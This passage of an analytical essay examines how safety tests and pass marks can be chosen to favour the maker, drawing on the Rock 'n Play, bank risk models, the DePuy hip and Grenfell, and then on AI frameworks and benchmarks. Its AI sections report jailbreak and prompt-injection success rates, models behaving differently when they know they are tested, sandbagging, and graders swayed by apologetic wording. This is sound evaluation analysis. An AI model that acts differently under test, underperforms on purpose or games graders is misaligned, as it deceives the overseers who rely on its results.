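Congress could displace much of this state law. When Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The Trump administration opposes separate state regimes, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would pre-empt state AI legislation if enacted. Developers must comply with the state laws unless Congress or a court displaces them.

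The states have prepared for a federal regime in different ways. Under its own terms, California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. California and New York also let developers meet their incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved. Illinois would accept an approved federal regime in place of its own act, but only if that regime also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those the act requires.

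## Choosing the hazards and the pass mark

A tester can follow a protocol perfectly and still miss a hazard that nobody chose to test for. This happened with the Rock 'n Play, an infant sleeper that Fisher-Price, a subsidiary of the toy company Mattel, sold in the United States from October 2009 to April 2019. Fisher-Price tested the product, and it met every applicable standard. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform later obtained internal documents and interviewed staff, so there is an unusually detailed record of how the hazard was left out of the tests.

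### The Rock 'n Play

The Rock 'n Play held a baby on its back at an angle of 30 degrees, and Fisher-Price advertised it for sleeping all night. Other infant sleep products were generally flat or tilted by less than 10 degrees. Pediatricians recommended a firm mattress but had published no view on angles, because no inclined sleepers were on the market. The closest evidence was a 2006 study in the *British Medical Journal* warning that infants sleeping in car seats, which tilt slightly more than the Rock 'n Play, could have life-threatening trouble breathing.

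Fisher-Price's Safety Committee, about eight staff with no medical expertise, raised concerns about the baby's position in three reports between August 2008 and February 2009. Its October 2008 audit rated the design "unacceptable" until staff had made sure the baby was properly positioned and compared the product with existing bassinets and gliders. The company then launched the sleeper without any research showing that a baby could sleep safely at a 30-degree angle. Kitty Pilarz, who chaired the committee, told House staff that this was not unusual, because "you don't see research saying things are safe". She said the company had relied on its own experience and on what it knew about angles that had caused trouble, as in car seats.

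The company consulted one doctor, a family physician, several times before the launch. According to Pilarz's notes, he said that pediatricians recommended that babies with reflux sleep at a 30-degree angle, or overnight in a car seat for months. The advice about car seats contradicted published warnings. When an employee asked about a small baby sliding down and becoming scrunched up, he answered that babies spend their entire time in the womb that way. Nobody checked these answers with a pediatrician. Pilarz had called her own pediatricians, but she didn't think they had called back.

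The company mostly tested for fit and convenience. In its play lab, specialists in child development watched how babies fitted into products and how easily parents could lift them out. Parents also took the sleeper home, observed their babies in it and answered questions the next day. Sixty-two infants took part in these home trials in 2009, which Pilarz said was more than usual. No doctor helped to analyze the results. Such a trial can reveal a loose strap or an awkward buckle, but is very unlikely to reveal that a baby who rolls over at night may suffocate.

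At launch the sleeper fell under the federal standard for bassinets and cradles, which did not limit the angle. In 2010 CPSC proposed a limit of five degrees. Fisher-Price objected that this would prohibit products that did not present the risk the limit was meant to address. CPSC then excluded inclined sleepers from the new standard and suggested that ASTM cover them instead. The ASTM committee, led by a Fisher-Price engineer, published its voluntary standard in May 2015, more than five years after the launch. It capped the angle at 30 degrees, the same angle as the Rock 'n Play.

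Roy Benaroch, a pediatrician, wrote to Fisher-Price in February 2013 that routine sleep in the Rock 'n Play was unsafe. The company replied that it "complies with all applicable standards". That could well have been true, because the standard in force at the launch did not address the angle, the five-degree limit had never applied to the sleeper, and ASTM's standard did not yet exist. Benaroch cited the pediatricians' guidelines, but those were medical advice, not a product standard. The company could have given the same answer after the ASTM standard appeared, because that standard's limit matched its product.

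Other manufacturers then used the standard as a substitute for research. Dorel, a competitor, told the House committee that it had not consulted any physician, scientist or other expert about its inclined sleepers, because it designed its products to meet ASTM specifications.

Fisher-Price had other warnings. In 2010 Australia's consumer regulator objected to promoting the product for sleep, and in 2011 Canada's health agency refused to let the company market it as a sleeper. Fisher-Price surveyed 327 expectant mothers and found that those unfamiliar with the product were more interested in buying a "Sleeper" than a "Soother". It withdrew the product from Canada and kept the name "Sleeper" in the United States. The name encouraged overnight use, which the company had not shown to be safe.

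Fisher-Price sold about 4.7 million Rock 'n Plays before the recall. The published death counts differ, partly because they cover different dates and circumstances. The latest count comes from a CPSC commissioner's 2023 statement, *Eight New Deaths in Rock 'n Play as Tragedies Mount*.

| Date | Who gave the figure | Deaths | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 16, 2018 | Fisher-Price, privately to CPSC | 14 | Deaths the company knew of |
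| February 16, 2018 | CPSC staff, internally | 17 | Included two newly received reports |
| April 5, 2019 | CPSC's public alert | 10 | Only infants who had rolled over, since 2015 |
| April 2019 | Consumer Reports | At least 29 | Based on data CPSC had released by mistake |
| April 12, 2019 | CPSC's recall notice | Over 30 | Infants who rolled over unrestrained, or died in other circumstances |
| June 2021 | House committee staff | More than 50 | The ten years on the market |
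| January 9, 2023 | A CPSC commissioner | Over 90 | Included eight after the recall; CPSC negotiated the number with Fisher-Price |

These deaths are associated with the product, but it may not have caused all of them. Fisher-Price argued in 2018 that the product was not defective and that extra bedding and rolling over explained many of the deaths, but nobody had studied the hazard of rolling over.

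### How a pass mark is set

For a rare and serious harm, a pass mark should start from the amount of harm that people would accept. The acceptable failure rate depends on how bad a failure is and how many people will use the product. Across 4.7 million sleepers, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 470 failures, which might be tolerable if they were torn covers but not if they were deaths. A careful firm then adds a margin, because conditions are usually worse in a home than in a test.

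Firms often cannot measure the harm directly, so they limit something else, such as an angle. CPSC officials told the House committee that ASTM had no written rationale for the 30-degree limit. Early discussions had started from a 45-degree limit for car seats and subtracted a "safety factor". Adding a margin was sensible, but the original limit was for a product that was not meant for overnight sleep.

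A firm may also compare its product with one that people already accept. In 2018 Fisher-Price hired the consulting firm Exponent, which calculated that babies were less likely to die in a Rock 'n Play than in a crib or bassinet. CPSC rejected the comparison because families hand down and resell cribs, so sales figures understate how many babies sleep in them and make cribs look more dangerous than they are. CPSC staff also thought Exponent had handled the babies' ages badly.

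### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a product has gone through *n* independent trials without a failure. Let *p* be its true chance of failing in one trial. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

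Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000. A hundred trials with no failures rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

Fisher-Price's 62 home trials could at best have ruled out a death rate above about 5%. Ninety deaths among 4.7 million sleepers is roughly one per 52,000, though this estimate is crude because several babies may have used the same sleeper. Ruling out a rate that high would have taken about 156,000 infants. The study would have needed even more because babies also die in cribs, so it would have required a comparison group.

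No company could ethically run such a trial. It would have to study how the harm happens, as CPSC eventually did. The agency paid $248,000 for a study led by Erin Mannen, a biomechanics researcher. Fisher-Price's global sales of its inclined sleeper were $35 million in 2017 alone. Mannen's team examined how infants' muscles worked in inclined sleepers and how much oxygen was in their blood when they lay face down. In September 2019, the team reported that babies who rolled over would tire faster than on a flat surface, and that none of the inclined products it evaluated was safe for sleep. Fisher-Price's auditors had raised a similar question in 2008.

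The 3/*n* rule also fails when trials resemble one another. Suppose an AI developer tests a model on 300 dangerous requests, each in 100 wordings, for a total of 30,000 trials. If the model refuses one wording of a request, it will probably refuse the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each group and *r* is the correlation within it. With *m* = 100 and *r* = 0.5, the 30,000 trials count as only about 594 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200.

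Adversaries are a worse problem, because they do not choose their requests at random. Even if they did, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would give an attacker who made 10,000 independent attempts a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attackers learn from each refusal, and when they find a method that works, they can share it with thousands of other people. A low failure rate on the developer's own questions is therefore weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

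xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 illustrates the difficulty. Its pass mark for deployment was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. About 60 clean, independent trials would support that claim, so it is cheap to test. But a person who made 20 independent attempts at exactly that rate would have a 64% chance of getting an answer.

### What AI developers look for

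AI developers cannot count catastrophes in advance either, so most of their thresholds describe something a model can do. The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026). The Meta and xAI rows describe frameworks from 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

| Developer and edition | Hazards with a threshold | What triggers action |
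|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, at two levels; sabotage by a misaligned AI; automated research | The company's judgement that a model gives significant help to weapon makers, could plausibly carry out sabotage, or dramatically speeds up research |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement | "High" capability requires safeguards before release; "Critical" requires them during development too |
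| Google, September 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; manipulation; misalignment; possibly others | A critical capability level, with lower "tracked" tiers for some hazards |
| Meta, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattack | A model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario |
| xAI, August 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; loss of control | Answering 1 in 20 restricted requests or more, or giving dishonest answers to half the questions in an honesty benchmark |

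A useful yardstick for company policies is the EU Code's list of four compulsory risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. Google's list covers all four. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattack, manipulation, or nuclear and radiological weapons, and OpenAI's has none for manipulation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, says that cyber is the only category in OpenAI's framework that triggers safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

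In September 2026 OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A model with the same skill would not cross any specific cyber threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic uses separate compliance documents to cover the hazards named in SB 53, and OpenAI similarly has a *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its older framework. An assessor needs to read both kinds of document and should not assume that they define catastrophe the same way.

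Some omissions are deliberate. According to AI News, OpenAI considers whether a risk is plausible, measurable, severe, unprecedented and immediate before deciding that a capability requires safeguards. Requiring measurability is reasonable, since a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. But it also means a serious hazard may stay off the main list because nobody has built a test for it. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological risk, autonomous replication and deliberate underperformance in a "research" group that it studies without full thresholds.

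Even the listed thresholds leave a lot to judgement. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold applies to models that "significantly help" people with basic technical training, without saying how much help is significant. Its higher threshold applies to models that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. The baseline for the higher threshold is a world with only the best AI of 2023. Fixing that date is a good idea, because otherwise each new model would look harmless compared with the last.

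The research threshold looks more exact. Anthropic considers it met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a model's effective scale normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold. To judge whether progress has doubled, the company still has to estimate how fast it would have been without AI's help.

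Until October 2024, Anthropic specified more of its evaluations in advance. It then began to require an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, because it thought predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious. The change makes sense for a technology that changes every few months, but it leaves outsiders without a simple number to compare with the result. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, now make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

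### When developers move the line

OpenAI had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025), but its April 2025 framework allows the release of a model with High capability if the safeguards are sufficient. The company also removed persuasion from the framework, saying it would handle the problem through rules for the model's behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Some experts praised the clearer categories. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company was quietly reducing its commitments by no longer promising to test fine-tuned versions of its models.

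On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security requirement in its ASL-3 standard, a set of protections for more dangerous models. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) describes this in its log of changes as a minor revision. The company reasoned that the weapons threat came more from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards than from the few employees who might be able to steal it. Eight days later, it announced that it was applying ASL-3 to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, objected that a company should not weaken a requirement at the last minute in order to meet it. Anthropic's argument is plausible, but it would have been far more convincing six months earlier.

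Anthropic made the largest revision in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI policy research group, accepts that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

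Anthropic also revised its research threshold in April and July 2026. The July version narrowed it by making clear that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic still stated in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the policy counts progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed.

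Some changes make the rules stricter. In September 2026, Google raised its security level for three kinds of dangerous capability and added the tracked tiers, which should give it an earlier warning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model against both the tracked and the critical levels for weapons. Google had initially withheld that model from the public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

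OpenAI's framework did not yet specify how to respond to a Critical model, as the online critique had pointed out in 2025, so the company had to work out much of its response as it went along. In August 2026, after a security incident and early evidence about Astra, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also tightened the isolation of its research computers and expanded monitoring, which takes roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company needs an approach that goes beyond the current framework. The threshold did lead to action, but OpenAI was defining some of the new requirements while already training the model.

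### If a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The argument for such a clause is that if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, withholding the same help protects few people and may lose the careful firm customers and influence. This argument is weaker if the rival's model is less capable, harder to obtain or likely to be withdrawn soon. The clause also turns an absolute pass mark into a relative one, as in 510(k) clearance. The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival limits how far it can relax its requirements, but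 a very careless rival would still leave it a lot of room.

Anthropic's clauses mostly work in the other direction. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their protections, again delaying if necessary. Anthropic has no specific duty to delay if a close rival is careless. But if it relies heavily on the argument that others are creating the same risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the decision.

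The policy also lets Anthropic pause when no clause requires it. On November 30, 2026, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Customers and investors of other companies cannot count on those companies to make the same choice.

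### Signs that a firm fitted the test to the product

The clearest warning sign is a limit that exactly matches the product, as ASTM's 30 degrees matched the Rock 'n Play. This doesn't prove bad faith, because the maker of a new product may know more about it than anyone else, and a committee needs some number to start from. But the limit should have a written reason, preferably one that predates the product and would have produced the same limit for a competitor's design. If the number comes from another product, the assessor should check that people use the two products in the same way.

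An assessor should also compare the firm's internal list of worries with its list of tests. Fisher-Price's auditors had recorded the baby's position as an open problem, so an assessor could have asked which test result resolved it. For an AI developer, the assessor should look for hazards that appear in its research papers or legal filings but have no threshold, and ask why.

A firm that loosens a pass mark shortly before a launch should be able to show that it would have made the same change if the product had already passed. Dated copies of earlier drafts and test results would help to settle this. Vague words such as "significant" also deserve suspicion if the firm defines them only after seeing the result.

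It is a good sign when a threshold has burdened the firm. OpenAI's Critical level imposed onerous restrictions on Astra, and Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold although it could have waited for firmer evidence. These cases are better evidence of a genuine test than a long record of passes, especially a record from a firm that cannot describe a result that would have made it stop. They do not show that the thresholds are in the right place.

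## Designing the test and choosing what is tested

A firm can gain an advantage without falsifying anything by choosing a test that is likely to favor it. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) calculated how much this can help when the person judging the result is rational and knows exactly what the tester is doing. Their example is a prosecutor who must report whatever an investigation finds but decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By choosing the investigation that maximizes convictions, the prosecutor gets 60% of defendants convicted.

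### A firm that cannot lie about the result

Suppose 60% of new products of some kind are safe, and a regulator approves a product only if it is at least 80% confident that the product is safe. The regulator would refuse every product if it had no test, but would approve the 60% that are safe if it had a perfect one.

The firm can get more products approved with a less accurate test. The best test for the firm passes every safe product and as many unsafe ones as the regulator will tolerate. Let *q* be the share of unsafe products that pass. Of every 100 products, 60 safe ones and 40*q* unsafe ones pass, so the regulator's confidence that a product that passes is safe is 60/(60 + 40*q*). Setting this equal to the required 0.8 gives *q* = 0.375. The test then passes 75 products, of which 15, or one in five, are unsafe. The regulator knows this but still approves all 75, because they meet its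 80% requirement.

Such a test can look ordinary. A wear test that simulates two years of use would pass every durable product, but also products that break in the third year. The firm can adjust *q* by making the test longer or shorter.

By its own weighting, the regulator does no better with this test than it would by refusing every product. If 80% confidence that a product is safe is the minimum it needs to approve it, it must regard approving an unsafe product as four times as bad as approving a safe one is good. The firm's test leads the regulator to approve 60 safe products and 15 unsafe ones, so the harm (15 × 4 = 60) cancels the benefit.

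Demanding more confidence that a product is safe helps, because the firm then has to design a more accurate test. The share of products approved is the base rate of safe products divided by the confidence demanded, here 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

| Rule | Unsafe products that pass | Approved, per 100 | Unsafe, per 100 approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% confidence, firm picks the test | 37.5% | 75 | 20 |
| 90% confidence, firm picks the test | 16.7% | 66.7 | 10 |
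| 95% confidence, firm picks the test | 7.9% | 63.2 | 5 |
| Regulator picks a perfect test | 0% | 60 | 0 |

Raising the required confidence from 80% to 90% more than halves the number of unsafe approvals without keeping any safe product off the market. This assumes that a better test is available at no extra cost. In practice, a regulator that requires more confidence than any test can provide will also refuse safe products. If it required only 55%, the firm would prefer not to test at all, because the base rate of safe products would already meet the requirement.

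The model assumes that the regulator knows the base rate, understands the test and sees the true result. It also assumes, often falsely, that the firm knows no more about its product than the regulator does when the firm chooses the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow think honest reporting is a reasonable assumption for drug trials, because companies must submit the design to FDA in advance. Kamenica (2019) explains that the outcome is the same even if the firm may withhold results, because a rational regulator would treat silence as bad news. This holds provided that the firm cannot forge results and everyone knows which test it chose.

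Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a firm less able to commit to honest reporting cannot gain more from a rational regulator. A firm may gain more if the regulator misunderstands the test or doesn't know what the firm tested.

### Banks that estimated their own risks

The best measurement of what firms do with this freedom comes from banking. From 2007, the international rules known as Basel II allowed German banks to use their own models to calculate how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) they had to hold against each loan. The main input was the probability that the borrower would default within a year, and a lower estimate meant the bank could hold less capital. Supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years.

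*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied loans of at least €1.5 million in the German central bank's credit register from 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, only 45, mostly large ones, adopted the new approach. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank reported estimates that set the capital requirement for some of its loans but had no effect on capital for others.

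On loans where banks stood to gain from a low estimate, they reported an average default risk of 1.76%, but 2.59% of the loans defaulted. On loans where they had nothing to gain, the same banks slightly overestimated the risk, reporting 2.62% when 2.17% defaulted.

The two groups of loans might have gone to different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also compared what different banks reported about the same company in the same year. The estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected a bank's capital requirement. By a rough calculation, using actual default rates would have required €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76% on the unsecured part of the loans.

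The underestimation was worst where a low estimate saved the most capital, among borrowers with low reported risk and at banks with little capital to spare. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, about 8.8% against 7.9%, which suggests they knew these loans were risky. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers had to infer the interest rates and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

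When a loan moved to the new system, its estimated risk did not change significantly, so the banks do not seem to have simply lowered their existing estimates. The bias was larger in loans made after the reform than in those made just before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left out unfavorable information that is hard to verify, such as doubts about a borrower's management, but they do not allege fraud.

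A more innocent explanation is that when several banks compete for a borrower, the one whose model is too optimistic may offer the best terms and win the loan. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, though they think the interest rates count against it. Another possibility is that the rules prevented banks from correcting bad models. That fits less well, because banks using the version of the rules that gave them more discretion had lower capital requirements relative to their losses.

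The later Basel III rules set minimum values for the estimates and limited how much capital a bank could save by using its own model. Behn and colleagues doubt that models written by supervisors would have solved the problem, because banks would have adapted to those too.

The comparison with AI safety tests has limits. A similar bias would be harder to find in estimates of catastrophic risk, because a loan either defaults within the year or does not, and the researchers had nearly 300,000 yearly loan records to check. The incentives also differ. A bank saved money with every small reduction in its estimate, whereas an AI developer gains mostly when a result falls on the right side of a threshold, so I expect its bias to be concentrated in close cases.

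### A hip that met the standard

The DePuy ASR, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moved against a metal cup, went on sale in Europe in 2003. According to The BMJ, the rules at the time did not require tests in patients before sale, and DePuy met the European standards for testing wear in a hip simulator. The simulator loads and moves the joint as millions of walking steps would, and engineers then measure how much material has worn away.

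Simulator tests reproduce standard walking with a hip implant in the best position, as Partridge, Tipper and colleagues (2016) explain in work on plastic cups. Surgeons cannot place every cup perfectly. If the cup is too steep, or the centers of the ball and cup do not line up, the ball may press on the rim, which engineers call edge loading. The ASR's cup had an arc of about 154 degrees, compared with 163 for its main rival, and this shallower shape left less room for error.

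Researchers Joyce and Langton examined X-rays of patients and found that the problems generally occurred with smaller cups set at steeper angles, according to IMechE's *inside story the failed artificial hip device*. Many of the failures were in women, because women tend to need smaller cups and the shape of the female pelvis made the angles worse. DePuy eventually recalled the hip worldwide.

According to a Newcastle University timeline, British surgeons' associations reported in March 2011 that up to 49% of patients with the ASR XL, one version of the hip, needed another operation to replace it within six years. The timeline also gives a figure of 29%, from registry data that year. Even the lower figure is terrible for a device that had passed its laboratory tests.

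Even if DePuy had added a steep cup to its protocol in 2003, it could still have obtained a reassuring result. Al Hajjar reports that tilting the cup in the simulator did not by itself reproduce the wear that surgeons saw in patients. The wear and metal particles resembled those from removed implants only when the engineers also let the ball separate slightly from the cup during each step and strike the rim when the foot landed.

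The official tests were slow to include edge loading. *The Effect of Variations in Component Positioning and Swing Phase Load*, a 2017 thesis, described requirements that still omitted it.

### The fire tests behind Grenfell Tower

DePuy's standard left out a difficult condition. The companies that supplied products for Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block where a fire killed 72 people in June 2017, had more say than DePuy over what they tested. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) describes how they used it.

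The outer panels, Reynobond 55 PE, were the main reason the fire spread so quickly. They had a polyethylene core between two thin aluminum sheets. Builders could rivet the panels flat to a frame or have them folded into trays, called cassettes, that hung on hidden rails. The European fire test required a specimen in one of the forms builders would use.

In December 2004, a French laboratory tested the riveted and cassette forms of a cladding panel for its manufacturer, Arconic. The riveted form appeared to earn a Class B rating. The laboratory stopped the test of the cassette form, which was later used at Grenfell Tower, after 850 seconds because the panel was giving off more than 400 kilowatts of heat. Arconic treated this as a freak result and told customers that the product was Class B in either form.

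Arconic's staff argued that cassettes should do better because they had fewer exposed edges. But a fabricator has to cut grooves in the aluminum to fold it, which exposes more of the core, and the folded shape can trap molten plastic. The inquiry also pointed out that Arconic had every reason to repeat the test if it thought the result was a fluke. The company had burned only one cassette specimen, while a classification normally required at least three.

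Even the riveted result is doubtful. Claude Wehrle, an Arconic employee, wrote in 2016 that the company had got its Class B rating by "arranging" the system to pass. The inquiry could not establish exactly what he meant, but it found that the specimen had an air gap of at least 50 mm behind the panel, while later tests used a more realistic 20 mm.

Celotex, which made insulation used behind the panels, needed to pass a different test to sell its product for buildings taller than 18 meters. In that test, a laboratory builds a large section of wall, lights a fire at the bottom, and measures the temperature with sensors higher up. Celotex's first wall failed in February 2014, and its second passed in May. For the second wall, Celotex used 12 mm outer panels instead of 8 mm ones. It also placed 6 mm fire-resistant boards over the upper sensors and covered the boards with 8 mm panels.

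The laboratory left the fire-resistant boards out of its report. Its technician said he had not known about them, but the inquiry concluded that he had. During the test, Celotex's product manager remarked that using the extra board was a shame commercially. The inquiry thought this was probably because nobody would put such a board there in a real building.

Even an accurate report would have covered only that wall. Celotex nevertheless promoted the insulation for tall buildings in general, and LABC, which represents local building inspectors, issued a certificate implying that it was suitable for them. In 2015 Celotex asked the consultancy Exova to judge from the test report whether four other wall designs would pass. Exova, which did not know about the boards, concluded that three would but could not be certain about the fourth, which had aluminum cladding.

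Celotex says that a cladding system containing the insulation met the criteria in a new test in April 2018. If so, at least one wall with this insulation can pass, but the result does not show how the 2014 wall would have performed without the boards, and it is no evidence about how the insulation performs behind polyethylene panels.

### What an AI benchmark measures

AI developers face the same choices and can change many of them much more cheaply than a company can rebuild a wall. The first choice is the benchmark, whose construct validity is the extent to which it measures what its name suggests.

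For *Measuring What Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models. When papers defined the ability they were measuring, almost half of the definitions were contested. About 27% relied on convenience sampling, such as reusing questions from an existing exam. In one of the paper's examples, a mathematics exam taken without calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not show that a model can handle harder numbers.

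A further problem is that some safety benchmarks closely track general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) scored many models on general capability, based on what their results on ordinary benchmarks had in common, and compared those scores with results on various safety benchmarks. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Some other measures, including tests of social bias, tracked capability much less closely.

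A safety benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with capability, because a model that makes fewer factual mistakes is safer for some purposes. But a developer could present a higher score on such a benchmark as progress in safety when it had only made the model more capable.

Some of the same researchers later tried to separate honesty from accuracy. Their MASK benchmark, published in 2025, first tests what a model believes without pressure, then gives it a reason to say something else. It counts an answer as a lie only if it contradicts the model's belief. Larger models were more accurate on this benchmark but not more honest. xAI used MASK for the honesty threshold in its 2025 framework.

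The choice of benchmark can also reverse the apparent answer. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) asked difficult questions about solving problems in a virology laboratory. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialties. A developer using this test would conclude that the model knew more than the experts.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Among those who could use AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. A developer that used this test could conclude that the models gave no significant help.

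Neither conclusion would be reliable. The quiz did not test hands-on laboratory skills such as pipetting. In the trial, so few people finished that it could easily have missed a real effect. A pooled estimate across the tasks put the AI group's success at about 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Newer models may also help more than those of mid-2025.

### Which model, with which safeguards

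An AI specimen includes the exact version of the model, its tools, its prompts and its safeguards. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high score for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The score ranked second on the leaderboard, but it came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd, TechCrunch reported that month. Meta had labeled the higher-scoring version as experimental, but readers could easily miss the label.

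Safeguards can make an even larger difference. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested filters that Anthropic had developed to block dangerous requests and answers. Of 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get around a Claude model's safeguards, 86% succeeded without the filters and 4.4% with them.

A developer could truthfully report either figure. The lower one applies to ordinary customers, who have to get past the filters. The higher one matters more if someone might steal the model or the developer plans to publish its weights, because an attacker could then run it without the filters. Even the lower figure holds only for the attacks tested. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a filtered model in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels of the challenge.

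Models now often recognize that they are in a test, so a specimen may behave differently once it reaches users.

### How hard the tester tries

A model's test result can depend on elicitation, the methods testers use to draw out its abilities. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model's performance on a set of hacking exercises improved by more than 40% with only eight hours of work on one high-end AI chip. The methods included refining the prompts, repeating attempts and training the model further on its own output.

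Sometimes a tester can improve a model's performance just by letting it run for longer. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), researchers including staff of the UK AI Security Institute tested models on simulated computer networks. They limited the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. A developer that stops testing at 10 million tokens measures only what an attacker with the same limit could do.

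A developer's incentives depend on the purpose of the test. A company has reason to bring out its model's best performance when it wants to advertise the model's coding ability, but a weak performance is more convenient when it tests hacking ability for a safety report. Because coding and hacking require many of the same skills, an assessor can compare the effort the company put into the two tests.

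The number of attempts matters for a similar reason. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%, so some targets evidently resisted repeated attacks.

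Finally, someone has to decide what counts as success. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet work on 18 real programming tasks. Its paper *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025) reports that 38% of the attempts passed the projects' automatic tests. When staff reviewed the code by hand, they found none that a project could have accepted without further work.

Many developers use another AI model as the grader. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 models as graders by having them pick the safer of two answers. Adding apologetic language to an answer could shift a grader's preferences by up to 98%. A model that had learned to apologize more could therefore score better on safety while giving just as much dangerous help.

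### What the protocol must record

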